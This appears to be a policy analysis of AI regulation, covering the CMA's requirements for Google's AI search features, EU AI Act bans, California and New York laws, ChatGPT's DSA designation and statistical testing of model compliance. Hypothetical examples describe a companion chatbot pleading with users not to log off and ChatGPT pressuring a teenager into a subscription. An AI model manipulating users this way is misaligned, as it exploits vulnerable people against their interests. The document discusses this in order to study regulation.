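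### What publishers can refuse

The other requirement is in a document of the same name, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026. Website owners had faced a choice between letting Google collect their pages for AI and disappearing from its search results, because Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, gathers material for both.

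Google must now let publishers withhold their pages from AI without leaving Search. Publishers can refuse two uses of a page, both in Search and in other products such as the Gemini assistant. The first is training, in which the page helps shape the model's weights. The second is grounding, in which Google's system retrieves the page when a user asks a question and the model bases its answer on it.

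Google must let publishers choose, by directory or by individual page, whether their content is used for grounding within Search. A newspaper could let AI Overviews use its recipes but not its investigations. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer the page-by-page choice.

Google must also give publishers data on how people use their content in AI features. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* call for the number of times the content appeared, the number of clicks, and the click-through rate (clicks as a percentage of appearances). Google must report these figures separately from those for the rest of Search, but it can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

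Publishers also wanted to know whether the clicks were valuable. The CMA requires Google to label visits that come from AI features, so publishers can check whether those visitors stay or subscribe. It decided against making Google produce a measure of quality because it thought publishers would trust their own assessment more than Google's, which seems right.

Google may not penalise a publisher for opting out, for example by ranking it lower in ordinary results. According to the notes, whether Google has broken this rule depends on its purpose, and Google may be unable to control every indirect effect on its rankings. A publisher whose traffic fell after it opted out would find it hard to prove why. The CMA could compare publishers that opted out with similar ones that stayed in, but the notice does not require Google to make that comparison.

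### Content that is already in the model

Publishers cannot make Google remove their content from search AI models already trained on it. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google confirmed that it could keep withheld material out of further training of these models, but said that removing content already in them was not feasible. The CMA accepted this, and the notes state that Google need not remove such content.

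The grounding control should therefore affect answers much sooner than the training control. If a newspaper opts out of both uses, Google must stop using its articles to ground new answers, but a model trained last year may still reproduce what it learned from them. The articles' influence will fade only as Google replaces its models with ones trained without them. Google's claim is about models it has already trained, and it could train a new one from scratch without the articles, but that would be expensive.

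This limits what a regulator can demand of a model already in use, because the company may be unable to undo something the model learned in training.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether Google respects an opt-out. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and see which pages each had collected. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more costly, and pointed out that someone would still have to check that Google did not pass pages from search to AI internally. In its reporting notice for this requirement, *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (3 June 2026), the CMA therefore asks Google how it has tested its controls, for example by trying to defeat them.

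### What "reasonable steps" concedes

Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI features, and to give users a clear way to reach the source. It may consider user experience, the look of the page and the variety of sources.

The CMA requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately, so Google can comply even though its model still makes mistakes. If the CMA had required accurate attribution outright, every wrong citation would have been a breach. The CMA concedes in its notes that AI features "cannot always be completely accurate", and its reason is that their responses are "inherently probabilistic".

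The concession is sensible, but the CMA set no limit on how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose Google checked 10,000 AI answers and found that 300 credited the wrong page. The requirement does not establish whether 3% is too high. If the rate rose to 5% in the next version, the CMA could ask what Google had done before releasing it, but the increase would not in itself be a breach.

Attribution is also different from accuracy. An AI Overview can cite the right page but misreport its content, or give a correct answer but credit the wrong site. On accuracy, Google only has to publish an explanation of how it ensures and measures the factuality of its answers and how it deals with errors, not the results of those measurements.

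The January draft of the notes had referred to factuality metrics. The CMA dropped them partly because AI answers can't always be accurate, but that doesn't justify keeping the error rate secret. It also worried that publishing figures for Google alone would put Google at a disadvantage, since nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. That is a fair concern when a requirement binds one company, but it wouldn't apply if every company with a frontier model had the same duty. Finally, the CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services. Such evidence will be hard to find while no company has to publish comparable figures.

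The CMA also refused to require a complaints procedure for wrong attributions, because Google's index contains billions of websites and a significant share of their publishers might complain. Publishers can instead use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that Google already offers to users, or withdraw the affected pages.

### Google's objections and what became of them

Google told the CMA that some of the draft requirements were unjustified and that reporting on several at once would create "near-constant regulatory red tape" (Google's consultation response). In a public statement, Google (2026) said that it gives its own products no special treatment in ranking and that the CMA had received no evidence of unfair ranking. Four months later, the Commission found that Google favoured nine of its own services.

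That objection is stronger in the UK than it would be under the DMA, because the CMA must judge each requirement proportionate before imposing it. The CMA relied on publishers' concerns and on the low cost. It estimated that a rise of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would outweigh the costs of Fair Ranking.

The CMA's two decisions record what changed after the consultation:

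| Issue | January draft | What Google wanted | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when publishers can't act on a change | At least 30 business days | 15 business days | At least 15 business days |
| Effects of ranking changes on markets | Google examines them and publishes a report | The CMA examines them | The CMA examines them |
| Audit at the start | Independent | Led by Google, with CMA oversight | None at first; a plan and regular reports instead |
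| Factuality of AI answers | Metrics mentioned in the notes | No disclosure | An explanation of methods, without figures |
| Opting out page by page | In the notes | Not required | Binding, after nine months |
| Training of AI models used in Search | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, except for content already in a model |

Publishers gained on the last two rows, which cover what they can refuse. DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, was among those who argued that, without a control over training, Google could get round an opt-out from grounding by training on the same articles. Google warned that a training control might damage its rankings and its ability to innovate, but later told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control.

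Most of Google's gains concern how compliance is measured and proved. Without an independent audit at the start, the CMA has no outside record of how Google ranked results before the duty applied. It can still commission an expert report or demand data if it becomes suspicious.

The CMA explained these decisions well. On the day it imposed the requirement, it listed the arguments on each point, named most of the organisations that had made them and gave its response. But it redacted some passages, and it took several of Google's proposals from submissions that it does not appear to have published.

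### Critics who wanted more

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the draft requirements would fail because they did not address the causes of Google's market power. The consumer group Which? (2026) wanted stronger measures soon, including fair ranking across the whole results page. In response to requests for a wider scope, the CMA said it had seen no new evidence to justify one, though it may still act on specialised search services and search advertising.

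Publishers doubted that opting out was viable. In the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, a few argued that if AI features filled more and more of the results page, opting out of them would amount to leaving Search. The CMA answered that traditional results still bring publishers a lot of traffic, and that it was not trying to stop Google innovating. It later promised to bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if publishers still could not get fair payment.

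In its *CMA Consultation* (2026) response, the retailer Lovehoney Group worried about the requirement's wording and predicted that Google would read it as narrowly as possible. This is reasonable to expect given the EU record, and terms such as "small subset" allow a narrow reading.

The criticism most relevant to AI models concerns how the CMA will judge compliance. Publishers quoted by Press Gazette complained that it would look at Google's processes rather than at changes in rankings, and they thought the six-month exemption too generous. The European Publishers Council had asked for monitoring based on effects. The reporting notice for Fair Ranking supports the publishers' criticism of the focus on processes, since it mostly requires policies, explanations and complaint figures. The CMA noted that no one had proposed specific metrics for judging whether the requirement works. But several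 businesses had suggested signs of commercial harm, including lasting falls in click-through rates, which could have been a starting point.

The CMA has better plans for monitoring the Publisher requirement. It intends to track how many publishers opt out, what happens to their traffic and whether Google signs more deals to pay for content. These figures would show whether publishers benefit, although a new AI feature launched in the same months could easily make the effect hard to detect.

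### Voluntary promises on app stores

The CMA took a softer approach to app stores, accepting voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on 10 February 2026. *The tiger awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, summarises them. Both companies promised to be more open about how they review and rank apps and how they use developers' data. Apple also promised a procedure for developers who want access to features of its operating systems.

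These commitments cover some of the same subjects as the Google Search requirements, but their legal force is different. Steptoe points out that affected companies can enforce a conduct requirement themselves, but not these commitments. If Apple ignored a developer's request, the developer could complain to the CMA, which might then begin work on a conduct requirement.

Commitments are quicker to secure than conduct requirements. The CMA accepted Apple's and Google's commitments more than four months before it imposed the Fair Ranking requirement, and nearly ten months before any of the search requirements took effect. Commitments may be useful while a regulator is still learning how a product works. AI companies' published behaviour rules are similar in that the company chooses the wording, but Apple and Google had to satisfy the CMA.

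The threat of a requirement can also change a company's behaviour. Google announced during the consultation that it was developing an opt-out from AI features in Search. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google would offer the controls worldwide. By August, Google was rolling out parts of them in the UK, according to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The timing suggests that the CMA's pressure worked, although publishers elsewhere were demanding similar controls.

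### No enforcement record yet

As of 5 December 2026, the Publisher requirement has been in force for two days, and Fair Ranking has not yet taken effect. The CMA therefore has no record of enforcing either, and nobody knows how it will interpret "reasonable steps" in a dispute.

A further requirement, on user choice, is still a proposal. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* (2026) reports that the January draft would have required Google to show a choice of search engines in its Chrome browser. The CMA (2026) published stronger proposals in September and was still analysing the responses in late October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026) page.

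Google's first compliance reports are due on 3 and 17 January 2027. Each covers the six months of preparation and only the first day the duty applies, so both will mostly describe Google's plans. The reports due in July 2027 will be the first to cover several months of AI Overviews and AI Mode under binding rules.

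## Laws that already govern how AI models behave

The CMA's requirements mainly protect website owners, so a regulator concerned about harm to a model's users has to look to other laws.

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and requires the makers of the most capable models to manage risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law from the DMA, makes the largest online services assess and reduce the harms they contribute to. Those services will soon include ChatGPT. In 2025, California passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on developers of frontier models. New York followed with the RAISE Act.

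| Law | What it fixes in advance | Applies from | Who enforces it | Top penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation | No manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | February 2025 | AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: "nudification" and child abuse material | No system that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 | AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
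| AI Act: models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| SB 243 | Disclosure, a self-harm protocol, reminders for minors | January 2026 | Injured users, in court | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow | January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
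| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| DSA: very large search engines | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | January 2027 for ChatGPT | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. As of 5 December 2026, the nudification ban has applied for three days. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, has had its enforcement powers for four months. The comparison therefore has to be based mainly on what the laws require.

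### A ban on manipulation that still asks about harm

Article 5 of the AI Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban is set in advance, but an authority applying it must prove that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It must also prove that this decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

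Suppose a companion app's chatbot pleads with users not to log off, and they stay an hour longer each night. The pleading is fairly clearly manipulative, but the authority would still have to argue that lost sleep is "significant harm" and that the pleading caused it. The Commission avoided much the same arguments in the Google Search case because the DMA did not require them.

The ban also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, a term that does not clearly apply to a model that learned flattery in training without anyone intending it. In its February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, the Commission takes the view that the ban can cover such a model.

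Since August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An inspector can check for the notice in a minute, without having to find anyone who was misled.

### The nudification ban

The newest prohibition comes much closer to a conduct rule for models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December, the date *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gave when the text was signed.

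A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose. It can also break the ban with a general image generator, if three things are true:

- The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works.
- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

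The recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, explain what "adequate" means. The safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because both conditions apply, the company can't defend a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters are just as weak. The recitals also list possible measures, from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs, but don't require any particular one.

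None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for reproducibility. If a prompt yields a forbidden image once in 50 attempts, a tester who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Most people would call that reproducible. A rate of one in 100,000 is less obviously reproducible, although a popular service would still produce such images regularly.

Testing is also legally risky, because a tester who succeeds may have created illegal material. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union tried to address this for child abuse material by counting red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among the legitimate activities that a defence under national law can cover. A tester in a country without such a defence would be taking a real legal risk.

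People and businesses that merely use a system break the ban only if they set out to make such material with it. This rightly puts most of the burden on the company that can change the system.

Nearly everyone can recognise the output the ban forbids, and there is hardly ever a good reason to produce it. Similar bans on other behaviours won't have this big advantage. Advice about drug doses, for example, is dangerous for one user and necessary for another, so a ban on it would need to cover context in much more detail.

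### Companion chatbots

SB 243 regulates chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes. The law may or may not cover a general assistant with memory, depending on how a court reads "capable of".

The law's duties vary in how much they require of the model. The company must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one. At least every three hours, the company must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. A timer in the app can show this reminder whatever the model says, so this duty is close to what Akman meant by self-executing.

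Compliance with the self-harm duty is harder to judge. A company may not offer the chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, and the company must publish it. An outsider can check whether a referral appears when a user mentions suicide, but the law does not specify how often the protocol may fail. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing distress.

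The weak part of SB 243 is its enforcement. The law requires operators to take precautions before harm occurs, but it lets people sue only after a violation has injured them, and it gives no agency the job of inspecting chatbots. A researcher who showed that a chatbot ignored one suicidal message in ten would have no claim under the law, and the family of a user who died would have a claim only when it was too late to prevent the death.

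China's internet regulator proposed more prescriptive rules in a December 2025 draft on human-like AI services. The draft called for a break reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The takeover would be easy to verify but expensive for a service with millions of users, and it would require staff to read some of people's most private conversations.

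### Duties to manage risk

The AI Act's main provisions on frontier models regulate the processes that providers must follow. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

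A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another adequate way of complying. Signatories write a safety framework that sets out the levels of risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They update the report if something materially undermines that reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

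This is management-based regulation as Coglianese and Lazer describe it. Its predictable weakness is that the companies choose their own limits. The AI Office can say that a limit is too generous, but the Code does not define a proper one.

One item in the Code bears directly on behaviour. In their report to the AI Office, signatories must describe how they intend the model to operate, including its principles, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. They must also supply the system prompt. The regulator can therefore compare what the model does with what the company said it intended, at least for companies that signed.

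### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and request access, including to source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

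The procedure leaves a lot of room for negotiation. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding information or action. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The process in Article 93 of the AI Act looks like the DMA's path from regulatory dialogue to specification, but the company proposes its own measures, and the article doesn't provide for public comment. The rival firms that argued about the Android measures, and may have improved them, would have no formal place in the discussion.

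The Act's list of punishable failures includes ignoring a measure the Commission has requested but, oddly, does not expressly include breaking a commitment the Commission has made binding. The Commission could presumably treat the broken commitment as evidence that the company had failed in its basic duty to reduce systemic risk, but it would have to make that case.

The European Commission has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. A scientific panel of 60 experts supports the AI Office. It is hard to judge whether this is enough, but legislators were worried and used the recitals of the Omnibus to call for adequate funding and sufficient permanent technical staff.

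### California and New York

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

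Unusually, California can penalise a company for failing to follow its own framework, even if nobody came to harm. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation includes such penalties, but it also requires an official to approve the company's rules first, which California does not. The company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can usually drop an inconvenient promise lawfully before breaking it.

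New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further than SB 53 by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December dropped this ban and moved close to SB 53, with incident reports due in 72 hours. The ban would have left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable, and perhaps few companies would have known in advance what was allowed, but it was the only part of the bill that concerned the model itself.

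Federal pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, threatens all of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't override a state statute by itself, because that takes Congress or a court. It exempted child safety from the legislation it asked for, which makes SB 243 a less likely target than SB 53.

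### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026), it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The DSA is the closest thing to a platform safety law. Like the DMA, it applies to companies according to their size, but it deals with illegal content and harm to users and society.

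The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine depends on its ability to search the web. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies on this basis.

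By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the service and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include harm to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must also set up an independent compliance function and pay for an outside audit every year. These duties apply even if the Commission has not shown that a particular user was hurt.

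### Whether the designation covers conversation

Most people do not use ChatGPT mainly as a search engine, and it is unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversation. The DSA should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

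Two arguments support a wider reading. First, as Il Sole 24 Ore pointed out, the decision refers simply to "ChatGPT" and does not single out the search function. Second, the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) could include the chat function. They note, though, that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging.

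The wider reading seems more workable. The same model can write both kinds of answer, and a conversation can move from a web search to personal advice within a minute. If OpenAI assessed only the searches, it would have to cut conversations into pieces that make no sense on their own. But the legal scholar Joan Barata thought the label would strain the DSA. In Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, Barata, speaking before the decision, wanted to separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers.

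When Verfassungsblog (2026) argued in February for designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), no court had applied the Act's definition of a search engine to generative AI. In 2025, the General Court dismissed Amazon's and Zalando's challenges to their own DSA designations, but those judgments would not settle whether a chatbot is a search engine.

The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as a platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan explains that OpenAI might have liked this because platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that a model's answers are somebody else's content. The search label avoids that implication, but it also leaves ChatGPT outside the DSA's direct ban on manipulative interface design (Article 25) and its specific duty to protect minors (Article 28), which bind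 only platforms. The risk assessment covers both subjects instead, and there OpenAI makes the first judgment about what is proportionate.

### What OpenAI has filed and what comes next

OpenAI already publishes its user numbers and transparency reports because the DSA's general duties for search engines applied before the designation. It also gives authorities a contact point and lets users report illegal content. Its first risk assessment is due in January.

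The public may wait much longer to see OpenAI's risk assessment. The first group of very large platforms came under these duties in August 2023 and published their risk assessments in November 2024, after the first audits. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would come out in spring 2028 and describe models that the company will probably have retired.

Researchers could get useful information sooner. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and lets other researchers use the service's publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. In principle, a psychologist could ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis. That would partly make up for the lack of complainants.

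The DSA's record with other services is mixed. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A case against TikTok moved much faster. The Commission opened it in April 2024 over the risk of addiction to TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok offered to withdraw the rewards from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding 105 days after opening the case. The rewards were a separate feature that TikTok could switch off, which helped. Developers can rarely do the same with something a model says.

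### Several regulators for one behaviour

A chatbot that manipulates its users could come under at least four EU laws at once. The DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, written by the EU's digital regulators, finds that the AI Act, the DSA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and consumer law all address manipulative design. The DMA can also apply if a gatekeeper uses such a design to get round its duties. The group complains that these laws lack common definitions, including one for AI services.

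If ChatGPT pressed a lonely teenager to buy a subscription, the AI Office could consider whether this broke the ban on manipulation, and the Commission's DSA team could ask about risks to minors. Irish regulators would be involved in the DSA and data protection questions, and consumer authorities across the EU could treat the sales pitch as an unfair practice. Each would ask OpenAI for some of the same information in a different form.

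The Omnibus simplifies some of this by giving the AI Office sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from its corporate group, with some sectoral exceptions. The Commission also supervises AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT falls into both categories. But if another company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the app. The two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same model, and the one supervising the app would have no direct power to make OpenAI retrain it.

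### The DMA and AI assistants

The consultation on the Digital Markets Act drew over 450 contributions, and AI and cloud computing were the most prominent subjects. Respondents disagreed about AI, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. Some thought the existing duties were enough if the Commission enforced them, others wanted generative AI added to the list of core platform services, and a smaller group thought any intervention was premature.

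The European Commission took roughly the first position, that the duties already apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service. Google therefore can't escape the ban on favouring its own services in rankings by having a model write the search results. The Commission has also raised with gatekeepers the use of personal data to train models, and has used ordinary competition law for other problems, such as Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

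Independent assistants are difficult to regulate under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, argues that a standalone shopping agent fits none of the DMA's categories of core platform services. For example, it is not an intermediary like Amazon's marketplace, because it acts only for the customer and needs no contract with the shops it visits. Göhsl would either define core platform services more generally or let the Commission add new categories without a full change in the law.

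The EU's Digital Markets Act may already cover some AI agents. An agent that orders groceries from a supermarket's website seems to meet the Act's definition of a virtual assistant, and the European Commission is still assessing whether to use that category.

ChatGPT could also come under the DMA as a search engine, which Vermeulen and Lemoine think is no longer far-fetched. Automatic designation is still years away, because the user thresholds cover three financial years and ChatGPT's search feature only launched in October 2024. To act before 2028, the Commission would have to open a market investigation. Either route would impose only the DMA's competition duties.

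### When a company's own rules bind it

In September 2026, Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in publishing behaviour rules, releasing a draft code that puts human control above finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). A company does not break the law merely because its model departs from such rules. A regulator needs a separate rule that attaches consequences to the company's promise.

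Consumer law is the most general law that already governs how AI models behave. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order.

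Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code of conduct that a business claims to be bound by can count as misleading consumers. The commitment has to be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy or use. The drafters were thinking of codes for whole industries, so it is uncertain whether one company's rules for its own AI model would count.

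These conditions let companies easily avoid liability. OpenAI states in its Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic warns in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect. A consumer who has read those warnings can hardly claim to have been promised perfect behaviour. Microsoft had not used its draft in training when the draft was published, so the document makes no claim about any product.

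The warnings are honest, and it would be a pity to punish companies for them. But consumer law discourages companies from making specific promises about safety. Suppose one company promises that its model will miss fewer than one suicidal message in 1,000, while a competitor says only that it cares deeply about vulnerable users. If both models miss one in 500, they are equally dangerous, but only the first company has broken a firm, verifiable promise, so its lawyers would advise it to delete the number.

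SB 53 reduces this problem by listing subjects that a framework must cover, so a company can't stay silent about them, though it can still be vague. The company could also keep its behaviour rules out of the framework, because SB 53 requires a framework only for catastrophic risks. That requirement doesn't reach most of a document like the Model Spec, which covers flattery, honesty and political balance.

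A legislature could remove the incentive to delete promises by requiring every company to measure missed suicidal messages with the same test and publish the result. The regulator could then set a limit that did not depend on how ambitious each company's promises were.

### The gap that is left

Current law is most specific about images that no reputable company wants to produce, and it requires the most documentation about disasters that have not happened. Between these extremes are harms that people meet in ordinary use, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, missing a sign of suicide, or giving a confident but wrong answer about a drug. SB 243 addresses one of these harms, for one kind of product, and leaves enforcement to the people who are injured.

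In the EU, the general duty largely exists already. From January, OpenAI must take effective measures to protect ChatGPT users' mental well-being, at least when they search. The Commission can issue general guidelines, accept what OpenAI offers, or open a case and argue that the measures were inadequate. But it has no procedure like the DMA's for specifying, within six months and without alleging a breach, which test ChatGPT must pass and how often it may fail. A conduct requirement would provide a way to do this. It could also cover a chatbot that never searches the web, which the DSA's search-engine rules don't cover however many people use it.

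California would need more, because it has no regulator to write such a requirement or run the test. The case for conduct requirements is weaker for weapons and other catastrophic risks, because the AI Office can already test models for those risks and order the models off the market. A second regime would mostly add another set of reports.

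## What controlled tests show about measuring compliance

A rule on how often ChatGPT may miss a suicidal message is only useful if someone can count the misses. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the messages, sends them to the model under fixed conditions and counts the answers that break the rule. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way, including against AI companies' published rules for their own products. These tests can identify a bad model fairly reliably, but it is hard to use them to show that a good model is just within a legal limit, or to predict how often it will break the rule in use.

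### How many runs a regulator needs

A model's answers are partly random, so a tester can only estimate its violation rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs with no violations. A model that passed could still break the rule up to 100,000 times in 100 million conversations of the same kind.

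Requiring zero violations can also fail models that comfortably meet the limit. A model with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the 0.1% limit, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 runs. If the regulator allowed one violation, it would need about 4,750 runs to support the same limit, but this model would fail only about 8% of the time. It seems fairer to run a longer test and allow a few violations.

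It takes more runs to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 runs per version. With 1,000 runs each, the tester would expect 10 violations from the old version and 15 from the new one, and chance often produces a gap of that size.

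These formulas assume independent runs, but testers often send the same prompt several times. Suppose a tester sends 300 prompts ten times each, and the results for any one prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much information as about 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 545 independent runs, and a clean result supports a limit of 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Testers usually learn more from adding prompts than from repeating them.

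Computing time is not the main obstacle. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own test suite for its published behaviour rules. The code's documentation, *model spec evals*, shows a sample run that produced and marked 587 answers in 40 minutes. At that pace, comparing two versions with 7,700 answers each would take about 17 hours.

### Whether models follow their makers' rules

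*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, was the earliest systematic audit. It split three companies' published rules into 118 statements and used a language model to write test prompts for each one. It kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and collected answers from 16 models made by six developers. Another model then judged whether each answer complied with the rule.

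For the main result, each company's own model graded how well the company's models followed its rules. Ahmed and colleagues considered this a minimum standard, since a company can hardly object that its own model is biased against it. Anthropic's models followed their company's rules in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76%, and Google's in 64%.

These figures don't rank the companies, because each was tested against different rules. OpenAI's rules, for example, called for refusals of about one sentence. Claude's longer refusals broke that rule, but Anthropic had never promised short ones. The Google document contained rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, not for the Gemini models that were tested.

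The researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers, so the 18% figure does not measure how often Claude broke its rules in ordinary conversations. Twenty prompts per statement is also too few to check any single rule closely, because a model that passed all 20 could still have a violation rate of nearly 14%.

OpenAI's sample run has similar limits. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, complied in 62% of cases overall, and in 39% to 70% depending on the part of the Model Spec. The run shows that OpenAI can produce a compliance rate, but it provides little evidence about the company's current models.

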